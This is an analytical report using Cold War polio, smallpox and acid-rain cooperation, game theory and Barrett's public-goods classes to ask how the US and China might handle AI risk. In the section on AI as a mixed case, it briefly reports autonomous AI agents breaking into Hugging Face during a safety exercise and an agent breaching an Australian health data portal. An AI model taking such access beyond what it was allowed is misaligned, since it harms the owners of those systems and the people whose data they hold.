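# Cooperation against an external hazard and mutual restraint of a contested technology

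## Two kinds of danger and how to tell them apart

Rival countries sometimes cooperate against a danger to both of them. How hard this is depends largely on the danger, and two Cold War examples lie near opposite extremes. The poliovirus paralysed children in both the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither government had made it or had any use for it against the other, and a vaccine that protected Soviet children did American children no harm. Soviet nuclear missiles also endangered Americans, but they were built to do so, and Soviet leaders valued them for that reason. Those leaders could remove the danger only by giving up something they wanted to keep, and they had little reason to do that unless Washington gave up something comparable.

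An *external hazard*, such as a natural disease, endangers both rivals and gives neither power over the other. A *contested technology*, such as a missile, is one that each rival wants because it brings military, economic or political advantage over the other. To limit a contested technology, rivals need *mutual restraint*, a form of cooperation in which each side gives up something it could do on condition that the other does the same.

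The United States and China now have to decide which of these descriptions fits artificial intelligence. Both governments see AI as a strategic advantage, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and both also face the risk that an autonomous system could start a cyberattack, disrupt critical infrastructure or create a crisis that neither intended. If that risk is like the virus, they can work on it together while still competing elsewhere, whereas reducing a risk like the missile would require them to limit the technology they are competing over.

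### The rivals then and now

The Cold War lasted from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The United States and its allies, many of them in the military alliance NATO, opposed the Soviet Union and the communist governments of Eastern Europe, most of which joined it in the Warsaw Pact. The two superpowers fought no open war against each other, but they armed opposing sides in other countries' wars, traded little, and built enough nuclear weapons for each to destroy the other.

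The United States and China, by contrast, trade on a vast scale, and companies do much of the competing in AI. Much of the rivalry is over the advanced chips those companies use to train and run their models. Washington restricts the sale of these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington added new curbs in November 2026, days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. VOA quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

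American officials talk about the AI race and the shared danger at almost the same time. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November, Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence" and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, but he also spoke of "bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). (His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, while elsewhere the term means AI far more capable than humans.) His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He also told CNBC that the United States would restrict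 sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

### Two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two of its simplest models often come up in arguments about cooperation between rivals.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, police hold two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they each get a token sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, where academics were working on military strategy.

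Two states deciding whether to build a weapon can be in the same position. In each cell of the table below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The exact values are illustrative.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back and 3 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. A therefore does better by building in either case. The same is true for B, so both build and get 1 when they could each have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting (here, building) whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Any four payoffs produce this result if they satisfy T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) goes to a lone defector, R (reward) to each side when both cooperate, P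 (punishment) to each when both defect, and S (the "sucker" payoff) to a lone cooperator.

The *stag hunt* goes back to an image in the writings of the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
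| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A hunts hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each side does best by matching what the other does, so it prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to cooperate, and to defect if it does not.

Trust can change A's best choice in the stag hunt but not in the weapons table. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. In the stag hunt, A can expect 4*p* from the stag and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from the hare, so the stag is better once *p* exceeds one third. In the weapons table, A can expect 2*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from building, so building is better by one point at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will hold back. Reassurance may therefore be enough for two hunters, but two states in a prisoner's dilemma need some way to penalize defection.

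Two countries can sustain cooperation by making each one's effort depend on the other's. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett imagines the United States and Canada agreeing to clean up the Great Lakes. Each would like the other to do all the cleaning, but they can sign an agreement under which each cuts its pollution if and only if the other does. Each can believe the other's threat to resume polluting, because neither wants to clean up alone. The threat gets weaker as more countries join, because those who punish a defector by withdrawing their own effort also hurt themselves and one another. Barrett's example is the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which other countries went ahead with after the United States declined to ratify it.

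That should be encouraging for a contest between two great powers, but a threat to retaliate deters only if each side can see that the other has cheated. This is why *verification*, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, matters so much in arms control. Retaliation must also come in time to matter. If a few months of cheating could produce a lead that the other side never closed, a promise to resume building afterwards would not deter much.

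Viruses correspond only roughly to the stag hunt and missiles to the prisoner's dilemma, since Barrett's account of disease eradication shows that a purely natural hazard can produce either game. Suppose a country would not bother to eliminate a disease at home while it persists abroad, but would do so once every other country had succeeded, because it could then stop vaccinating. Eradication is then a coordination problem, much like the stag hunt. If the last country would not find the effort worthwhile even then, although all countries would be better off without the disease, eradication is a prisoner's dilemma, and governments have an incentive to shirk.

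*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the two games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. One obvious difficulty is that a payoff table takes each government's preferences as given, while governments often misjudge what the others want.

### Barrett's classification

Barrett also sorts the problems themselves. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett 2010, first published in 2007) examines what incentives countries have to supply *global public goods*, which are benefits that reach every country if they reach any, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Barrett divides these goods into five classes according to what their supply depends on. The table below draws on the version that AI Impacts (2016), a research group concerned with the future of AI, reproduces from the book.

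| Class | Supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Defence against asteroids | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort by any country | Eradication of a disease | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Yes |
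| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, once enough countries take part |

The difference between an aggregate effort and a weakest-link good is easiest to see in small countries. Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to matter much to the climate. But polio is not eradicated until every country, however small, is free of it.

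Each class describes a remedy more than a danger, and the same danger can call for several remedies. Securing nuclear materials counts as a weakest-link good, while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons counts as mutual restraint. Infectious disease appears in several places in the table. Stopping an outbreak at its source is a single best effort, eradication is a weakest-link good, and bans on biotechnology research fall under mutual restraint.

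The dangers of AI can be divided in much the same way. AI Impacts applied Barrett's classes to a future in which governments lead the development of AI far more capable than humans. It classed the technical problem of controlling such a system, taken in isolation, as single best effort, like asteroid defence, and the problem of preventing one state from capturing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. AI Impacts warned that a race could lead states to put speed ahead of safety, so the comparison with asteroids holds only if nobody is racing. Even without a race, the comparison seems a little too optimistic. One country may discover how to control a powerful system, but the discovery protects everyone only if every developer of such systems applies it, which seems closer to a weakest-link problem.

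Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the scheme too far when he treats bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, since many people have no settled view of whether they want such bans. Anomaly thinks the scheme is useful where everyone can readily recognise an outcome as beneficial. Governments readily saw the benefit of ending smallpox, but they may not agree that the danger from AI is real. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the worry about runaway AI as academic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

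Barrett's five classes also do not distinguish between giving up a refrigerant, which loses a country money and convenience, and giving up a missile, which loses it power over an adversary. That difference matters a great deal between rivals. In the 2006 chapter, he calls it "mutual restraint" when countries stop using chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, while the table in his book puts the same case under aggregate effort, and either label is reasonable.

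### Five questions to put to a danger

The following questions are meant to bring out that difference. They are this report's own device and not an established test.

1. Does the danger come from the rivals' own activity? Polio came from nature, and each government could fight it without accusing the other of anything. Missiles came out of the rivals' own factories, so any proposal to reduce the danger was also a demand that somebody stop doing something.

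2. Does the dangerous thing give one side power over the other? If it does, each government will look at an agreement for *relative gains*, meaning what one side gains compared with its rival, and will suspect the other of doing so too. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" regard American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

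3. Does it strike both sides, whoever causes it? An infection can cross a border in either direction. Barrett says the same of a bioterrorist attack, since a pathogen released in one country leaves all the others vulnerable. A missile goes where its owner aims it, although the owner may then suffer retaliation.

4. Is the remedy something added or something given up? A vaccine is an addition. One country can develop it first and share it afterwards, as happened with polio, and be no weaker for having done so. A government that scraps its weapons first takes a risk that the other side may never repay.

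5. Does cooperating reveal secrets? Doctors can usually exchange case counts and vaccine samples without exposing much of military value. Inspectors who count missiles have to see what an army would prefer to hide.

The answers for a natural virus are mostly the opposite of those for a nuclear missile. Other dangers can produce a mix of answers, and then external hazards can't be cleanly separated from contested technologies. Factory smoke that drifts across a border comes from a country's own activity, and reducing it may mean closing plants, but the smoke gives no one leverage over the neighbour. A pathogen may arise in nature and infect people regardless of nationality, but a government may still decide to grow it as a weapon.

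AI is also a mixed case. It resembles the missile on the first two questions, because the rivals' own companies and laboratories build it and both governments expect to gain power from it. Whom it harms depends on the kind of failure. VOA cites a report that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An American system had thus caused trouble in an allied country, apparently without any government intending it. A military system working as intended would instead harm the target its commanders had chosen.

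The remedies also differ in whether they add a precaution or require giving something up. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Testing adds a precaution, but when a model fails, its developer has to hold it back while a competitor carries on. Secrecy is a problem even for the modest step of warning each other about accidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long a channel for such warnings lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

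## Polio and smallpox as enemies of both blocs

Before vaccines, there were about 650,000 polio cases a year worldwide, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate cited in *Albert Bruce Sabin* (Orsini and Martini, 2022). *Socialist Utopia in Practice* (Vargha, 2017), a history of polio care in 1950s Hungary, quotes a physical therapist who took a feverish child from her mother at an outpatient clinic and ran for a doctor. By the end of the corridor, the girl was completely paralysed. Vargha finds that caring for such patients suited the communist government's language about the equality of women and the end of class barriers, but also showed how far reality fell short of it. Hungary's leaders therefore had political as well as medical reasons to want polio gone.

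### Sabin's vaccine goes to Moscow

The United States had the first effective polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk made from inactivated virus. In 1954 he began testing it on nearly two million American children in a randomized, placebo-controlled trial. Neither doctors nor families knew who had received the vaccine. *Fool’s-gold science*, an article on how researchers test vaccines, gives the result announced in April 1955 as 80 to 90 per cent protection.

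Albert Sabin, who ran a laboratory at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, developed three live strains of poliovirus that people could safely swallow to become immune. The vaccine was cheap to produce and needed no injection, but he still had to show that it worked in a very large population.

Salk's success was probably the main reason Sabin could not run a large field trial of his own vaccine in the United States. Such a trial needs many children who are still vulnerable, and after 1955 American parents could have their children vaccinated with Salk's vaccine, which worked. It would have been hard to ask millions of them to wait for an unproven alternative.

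The Soviet Union could test Sabin's polio vaccine on a large scale. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) reports that in 1956 the US State Department and its Soviet counterpart put Sabin in touch with two Soviet virologists, Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev. The two men visited Cincinnati, closely watched by a suspected KGB operative, and Sabin went to Moscow the same year. Within two years his strains had reached the Soviet Union, packed in dry ice, and Chumakov's laboratory produced the vaccine in bulk. The Soviet health minister then obstructed large trials, and Chumakov had to go over his head to the Kremlin. This was the most serious obstruction Hotez describes, and it came from within the Soviet government and had little to do with the United States.

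*Fool's-gold science* reports that the trials started with 20,000 children. No Western trial came close to their final scale. In *Vaccine Diplomacy*, Hotez (2014) puts the number at 10 million children at first and eventually 100 million people under 20, and dates the collaboration to 1956–1959.

The Soviet trials had a weaker design than Salk's. Doctors gave the vaccine and observed what followed, without a placebo group. Polio came in epidemics, so cases might have been low after a vaccination campaign even without the vaccine. Hotez reports that a WHO representative examined the trials and confirmed that they were safe and that the vaccine prevented the disease. One representative can hardly have checked the records of millions of children, but Soviet officials had much less reason to deceive the WHO about a vaccine than to deceive an arms inspector, because a false report would have left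 their own children unprotected.

The concern about safety was legitimate, because people who swallow a live vaccine excrete the virus and others pick it up from them. Some doctors welcomed this because it immunized people the campaign had missed. Others feared that the virus would regain its virulence as it spread from person to person. Chumakov addressed this risk by vaccinating the whole vulnerable population at once, so that the virus soon ran out of new people to infect.

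East Germany followed his advice in the spring of 1960. *Immunisation under conditions of scarcity*, a history of East German vaccination, describes three-day campaigns in which health workers gave the drops to everyone aged two months to 20 years, in nurseries, schools, universities and workplaces. Wanke and Bruns (2022) report in *Die Impfaktion gegen Poliomyelitis in der DDR im Jahr 1960* that polio had almost vanished from the country within a year. That is better evidence than the Soviet trials alone, although East Germany had no comparison group either. Hotez writes that by 2017 the vaccine had stopped transmission everywhere except Afghanistan and Pakistan.

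### Zhdanov's proposal and the lean years

Fighting smallpox required far more of the two governments than exchanging virus strains. The disease killed about a third of those who caught its most common form and scarred the survivors. In *A Pox on Your Narrative*, a history of the campaign against smallpox, Manela cites an estimate that the disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than twice as many as all that century's wars.

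In May 1958 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, met in Minneapolis. The Soviet Union sent its first delegation since walking out of the organization a decade earlier. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, opened his speech with a letter from Thomas Jefferson to the inventor of the smallpox vaccine, then called on the WHO to eradicate the disease worldwide.

His case rested mostly on cost. Compulsory vaccination had stopped smallpox from circulating in the Soviet Union by 1936, but travellers kept bringing it back from Afghanistan and Iran. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, records 537 imported cases between 1950 and 1957. Manela writes of hundreds every year, which looks too high. Countries without smallpox therefore had to keep vaccinating everybody indefinitely. Eradicating the disease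 where it survived would cost less, and afterwards nobody would need the vaccine.

The Assembly adopted the idea unanimously in 1959 but did not provide the money. The WHO's director-general estimated that 977 million people lived where smallpox was endemic and that vaccinating them at ten cents each would cost $97.7 million. The planned WHO budget for smallpox in 1960 was about $191,000, and nobody at the Assembly remarked on the difference.

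The United States, the WHO's largest donor, had stayed silent. It was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no role, and which Moscow regarded as a bid for influence in poor countries. American officials thought that if the Soviets wanted to show enthusiasm for international health, they could join the malaria campaign. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field, according to Manela, and Soviet delegates complained about this at the Assembly.

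Malaria eradication then failed as mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, the insecticide on which the plan depended. Smallpox looked much easier to eradicate, since it had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed visible symptoms, and a good vaccine already existed. American health experts had come to agree on this by the early 1960s. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson wanted to show a commitment to international cooperation while the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. He announced that the United States would work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

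In 1966 Marcolino Candau, the WHO's director-general, requested $2.4 million for smallpox in the 1967 budget. He doubted that eradication was possible and feared another humiliation after the malaria campaign. When rich countries objected to the increase, he offered to cut the smallpox funding. France and the United States proposed lower budget ceilings, but developing countries outvoted them, and the budget passed by the narrowest margin of any in the WHO's history.

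### The intensified programme

The enlarged campaign began in 1967, when smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and killing an estimated two million people a year. Donald Henderson, an epidemiologist from the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), ran it from Geneva while the American government paid his salary.

The Soviets had wanted a Russian in the post because the programme had been their idea. Henderson needed their vaccine and approached the head of their delegation, Dmitry Venediktov, with some apprehension. By Henderson's account, Venediktov replied that Moscow had checked him out, thought him honest and would support him fully. From then on, Henderson took care to credit the Soviet Union with starting the programme. When some Soviet vaccine was substandard, he settled the matter privately and told WHO colleagues not to discuss such problems openly.

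The two countries' contributions complemented each other. Soviet laboratories could make enormous quantities of freeze-dried vaccine, which stayed potent for over a month in tropical heat, whereas liquid vaccine lost its potency within days. An American company, Wyeth Laboratories, had invented a two-pronged needle that picked up just enough vaccine for one person. It used about a quarter of the usual amount, so each shipment could vaccinate about four times as many people. Wyeth waived its royalties on needles made for the WHO.

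Health workers also changed their method. The original plan to vaccinate almost everyone proved impractical, so they began finding outbreaks early and vaccinating the people around them. Zhdanov's report had suggested a similar technique as a supplement in 1958. More than 150,000 people worked on the campaign, most of them from the countries where smallpox survived, and they kept working through civil wars in Nigeria, Bengal and the Horn of Africa.

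American and Soviet officials agreed on eradication more readily than some of the people they were vaccinating. Because a single surviving outbreak could restart the disease, the staff could not pass over people who refused. The staff usually persuaded them, sometimes paid them, and occasionally used force. Manela recounts a night raid on the home of an Indian tribal leader who believed his religion obliged him to resist. The team vaccinated him after a violent struggle.

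The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977, according to Pfizer's *Smallpox Vanquished*. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

### What the Soviet Union gave

Published figures for Soviet vaccine gifts range from 25 million doses to 1.7 billion, mostly because they count different things. Hotez gives 450 million, and the total in the last row is Manela's. The other figures below come from two more chapters of the WHO's history, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* and *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*.

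| Soviet doses | What the figure counts | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | The opening gift to the WHO | Pledged 1958, delivered 1960–64 |
| 450 million | Vaccine for eradication campaigns in developing countries | 1962–66 |
| About 700 million | Gifts made directly to other governments | 1961–66 |
| More than 1,400 million | Gifts made directly to other governments | 1958–79 |
| 298 million | Gifts made through the WHO | 1967–84 |
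| Nearly 1,700 million | The two previous rows together | 1958–84 |

One extra year can hardly explain the difference between 450 million and 700 million. The WHO's figure is probably more reliable, since people who had run the programme helped compile it. Neither figure covers the whole Soviet contribution, most of which went directly to India, Afghanistan, Burma and other countries rather than through the WHO.

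Manela compares the 1.7 billion Soviet doses with the "roughly two billion" used in the whole campaign, but two billion looks more like the number donated. Soviet and American gifts to individual governments, plus everything given to the WHO, come to about 2.06 billion. That total excludes the vaccine that countries made for themselves, and India's laboratories alone produced more than 550 million doses between 1973 and 1977. The Soviet Union therefore gave about four fifths of the donated vaccine, but a smaller share of all the vaccine used.

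The Soviet contribution looks much more modest in dollars. The WHO valued Soviet help from 1967 to 1979 at $8.8 million, compared with $15.7 million from Sweden and $25 million from the United States. But it priced donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, while production in an industrialized country cost $30 to $40. The Soviet figure would roughly double at that cost. American support included the vaccine and most other supplies for 20 countries in western and central Africa, and later helicopters for Ethiopia.

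### Why finishing the job paid

International aid for the smallpox campaign came to about $98 million between 1967 and 1979, not counting what the affected countries spent themselves. Lawrence Altman, a doctor writing in the *New York Times* in 1979, expected eradication to save $1 billion a year on quarantine, vaccination and treatment, though he did not separate rich countries from poor ones (quoted in ABC News, 2025). *Smallpox Eradication*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the cost of keeping smallpox out of the United States at $15–20 million a year. The United States spent $32 million on global eradication, so it recovered its money in about two years.

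These savings depended on every country succeeding, since eradication is a weakest-link good. Barrett argues that a country might eliminate smallpox only after all the others have. Suppose a country's own smallpox cases cost it *h* a year, and guarding against imported cases costs another *g*. If it eliminates smallpox at home while the disease persists abroad, it saves *h* but must keep paying *g*, as the Soviet Union did after 1936. If every other country has already eliminated the disease, it saves *h + g*.

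Let *e* be the yearly equivalent of the cost of elimination. If *e* is less than *h*, a country will eliminate the disease whatever the others do. If *e* is between *h* and *h + g*, it will do so if it expects every other country to. If *e* is greater than *h + g*, it will not find elimination worthwhile even if it is the last country with the disease, so somebody else has to pay.

The United States had good reason to pay for eradicating smallpox abroad. It no longer had any cases of its own, so it could save its *g*, $15 million a year, only by getting rid of the disease in other countries. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, saving that amount every year for ever has a present value of $300 million, about three times the entire international bill. Washington could therefore have paid the whole bill without a Soviet promise to pay in return and still come out ahead, provided that the campaign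 succeeded. In the weapons game, by contrast, a side that holds back alone gets the worst result.

Governments still tried to leave the cost to one another. In July 1975 the programme had $345,000 of the $1.56 million in outside support it estimated it would need for 1976. By February 1976 the only known cases were in Ethiopia, and Henderson wrote to a colleague that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May. The WHO had cut its own smallpox allocations by 29 per cent while appealing for donations. *The Intensified Programme* attributes every voluntary contribution to personal, often repeated appeals by the staff. Every country stood to gain from eradication, but would gain just as much if another paid. The sums were small enough for a few willing donors to cover the shortfall.

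Polio shows how long the last stage of eradication can take. The global campaign against it began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000. It has cut cases by 99.9 per cent and, by CSIS's count, spent more than $18 billion, but cases have not reached zero.

### The five questions

As natural diseases with a vaccine for a remedy, polio and smallpox give mostly the answers one would expect of an external hazard.

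Countries shared the danger of smallpox unequally. By 1958 vaccination had removed the disease from North America and most of Europe, and the people still dying of it lived mainly in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil. For the superpowers it chiefly meant expense and occasional imported outbreaks. This may have made agreement easier, since neither was asking the other for a large sacrifice, but it also helps to explain why both were content with a tiny programme for so long.

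It is less clear whether smallpox gave either side power over the other. The natural disease did not, but the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate it. Both governments also wanted credit in poor countries for curing people, and one side could gain that credit at the other's expense.

Cooperation revealed few secrets, even though laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of field specimens. Health work is not always so separate from security, however, and people who suspect a vaccinator of spying no longer see a vaccine as harmless. Hotez describes the CIA's alleged role in a fake vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, meant to confirm the identity of Osama bin Laden's relatives. Extremists have since murdered vaccinators in Pakistan, and Hotez thinks some of the killings may have been retaliation.

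### Rivalry as a motive

Manela argues that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was a large part of why they acted against smallpox. Moscow proposed eradication partly to take the initiative from the American malaria programme and partly to display a success of Soviet medicine. Washington joined partly to repair its image. Johnson spoke to foreign audiences of going beyond the Cold War, while one of his officials defended health aid at home by calling disease and poverty "the best breeding place for Communism".

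Manela's evidence for this is persuasive, but it also shows that rivalry did harm. The United States gave a cheap and sensible proposal no real support for seven years, largely because it came from Moscow and competed with an American project. This was a clear case of concern with relative gains, since Washington would have saved money if smallpox had disappeared, whoever took the credit. Doubts about whether eradication was feasible also held the programme back, so rivalry does not explain the entire delay, but by the end of those seven years smallpox was killing around two million people a year.

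Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union became useful when they began competing to supply aid against disease. To look more generous than the other, a government had to send more vaccine or money, and either brought eradication closer. Competition over missiles had no such benefit, because getting ahead meant building more of the weapons that endangered the other side. Health cooperation could work without friendlier relations, provided the two governments were competing to give aid.

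The superpowers also needed a way to share the credit, and the WHO could take credit that neither would have conceded to the other. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had seen a similar advantage in 1957, when he said that the United States would be credited with altruism instead of power politics if it pursued its foreign policy through the UN.

After the first political decisions, leaders on both sides mostly lost interest, which left mid-level officials such as Henderson and Venediktov freer to act. Manela thinks this helped the programme. It offered little leverage over other governments, so presidents had little reason to interfere. The officials on both sides also believed that modern science could conquer disease, whatever they thought of each other's economic systems.

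Henderson remembered the Cold War intruding only once. Near the end of the campaign, his staff had adopted a phrase about the "final inch" from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, and the Soviet co-author of the final report insisted on leaving it out. Manela suspects that Henderson's memory was too generous, since the documents show a relationship "more fraught and fragile" than the one he described.

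## Acid rain and pollution that neither side used as a weapon

Unlike polio and natural smallpox, acid rain came from the rivals' own power stations and factories. Reducing it meant burning cleaner fuel, installing expensive equipment or running those plants less. Even so, countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, and in 1985 many of them promised specific cuts.

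### How a chimney in one country kills fish in another

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when they burn. This gas can react with water vapour and ozone to form sulphuric acid, which falls in rain and snow or settles as dry particles. Sulphur can stay in the air for up to a week and come down hundreds or thousands of miles away, as Wetstone and Rosencranz explain in *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*. Acid that soaks into the soil releases aluminium, which washes into lakes and poisons fish.

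Governments made the problem worse when they tried to clear the smog from their cities. They built power stations with tall chimneys, which spared the people nearby but spread the sulphur across Europe, according to AirClim (2023), a Swedish group that campaigns on air pollution.

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén described acid rain in a newspaper article, "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". Sweden took the matter to the OECD, an organization of Western industrial countries. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, recount that the OECD's air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had drifted between continents.

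Eleven Western European countries then pooled their emission figures, measured the sulphur in their air and rain, and modelled how the wind carried it. They called the results "blame matrices", tables of how much of each country's sulphur landed on each of the others. Murdoch and Sandler, in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, a working paper by two economists, reproduce a later matrix that covers 26 countries in 1985. Adding up some of its rows and columns gives these estimates, in thousands of tons of sulphur:

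| Country | Received from the other 25 | Sent to the other 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 94 | 8 |
| Soviet Union | 1,136 | 275 |
| West Germany | 415 | 439 |
| Britain | 71 | 367 |
| East Germany | 183 | 1,156 |

Almost 90 per cent of the sulphur that fell on Norway came from abroad, so closing all its own plants would not have saved its trout. Britain sent Norway 21,200 tons of sulphur in 1985 and received only 200 tons from it, so Norway could not threaten to pollute in return, as the United States and Canada could over the Great Lakes.

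Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) treats shared pollution as roughly a prisoner's dilemma. Britain and Norway did not quite fit this model, because Britain would have paid for most of the cleanup while Norway got most of the benefit.

A simplified version of Murdoch and Sandler's model shows how far a country's interest could differ from Europe's. Let *c* be the cost of removing a ton of sulphur, *d* the damage a ton does where it lands, and *a* the share of a country's emissions that lands at home. A government that cares only about its own territory will remove the ton if *c* is less than *ad*. For Britain *a* was about 0.26, and another 0.20 of its emissions fell on the other countries in the matrix. If *c* was between 0.26*d* and 0.46*d*, removing a ton was worthwhile for Europe but not for Britain. For the Soviet Union *a* was 0.49, because its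 territory was so large.

The matrix also shows that little of the sulphur passed between the main adversaries. Nearly four fifths of the foreign sulphur that reached the Soviet Union came from its Warsaw Pact allies, especially Poland and East Germany. The United States quarrelled over acid rain with Canada, also an ally. The worst case between the two blocs was in Germany, where East Germany sent West Germany 163,000 tons and received 52,000 tons from it.

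### Norway takes up a Soviet proposal

Tension between the two blocs eased in the 1970s, a period known as *détente*. Its high point was the Final Act that the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries signed in Helsinki in 1975. Among other things, the Act named air pollution as a subject for cooperation (UNECE, 2019). UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, was a natural place to negotiate because it had members from both blocs.

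IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute's *Acid Rain* (2018) records what participants in the talks recalled at a 2017 symposium. They said that the Soviet Union pressed for cooperation on air pollution, that Western governments were sceptical, and that Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Norway's environment minister, went to Moscow and brought the two sides together. One of the Norwegians present said that no other Eastern country would have joined an agreement without the Soviet Union.

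Moscow probably cared more about having an agreement with the West than about reducing sulphur pollution. It wanted détente to keep producing results, and the environment was a much more comfortable subject than human rights, which the Final Act also covered. Most of the foreign sulphur on Soviet soil came from allies, and Moscow could have raised that with them without involving Western countries such as Norway.

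Some historians credit the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016) summarizes the research of the historian Rachel Rothschild, who instead traces the joint monitoring of air pollution to a group of Norwegian scientists and officials. Both views could be right if Moscow wanted some kind of environmental agreement and the Norwegians proposed acid rain as its subject. Norway then used its support in the East to draw the reluctant polluters of the West into negotiations.

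Ministers adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva on 13 November 1979, and 32 countries signed it, including both superpowers. The polluting countries had resisted targets, so the convention set no limits or timetable. Its signatories agreed that the problem was serious and that they would study it further. Six weeks later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and détente collapsed, but the work on air pollution continued.

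### The monitoring network

The signatories' most concrete shared project was EMEP, a European monitoring programme that had begun in 1977. Stations in the member countries measured sulphur in air and rain. The organizers gave them standard methods, trained their staff and compared their laboratories' results, so that a reading from Poland meant the same as one from Sweden. Modellers combined national emission figures with weather data to calculate where the sulphur had gone.

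In principle this made lying harder, because if a country understated its emissions, its neighbours' stations would measure more sulphur than the model predicted. The model was too rough to reveal a small understatement, but a large one would have been difficult to hide.

The Soviet Union still did not want to reveal where its power stations were, since they would be targets in a war, and it resisted having monitoring stations on its territory. Rothschild (2016) argues that the fear of sharing data with an enemy shaped both the monitoring network and the way scientists modelled the pollution.

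### A 30 per cent cut, in one of two ways

In 1980 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests, and newspapers published many pictures of dying trees. Researchers never firmly established that acid was the only cause, and Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms "often exaggerated". But the alarms led West Germany, which had been among the big polluters, to change its policy because its own forests were now at risk.

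Countries that wanted to go further than the convention formed a "30 per cent club", and its target became a treaty, the Helsinki Protocol of 8 July 1985. Each party promised to reduce its yearly sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels, as soon as possible and by 1993 at the latest.

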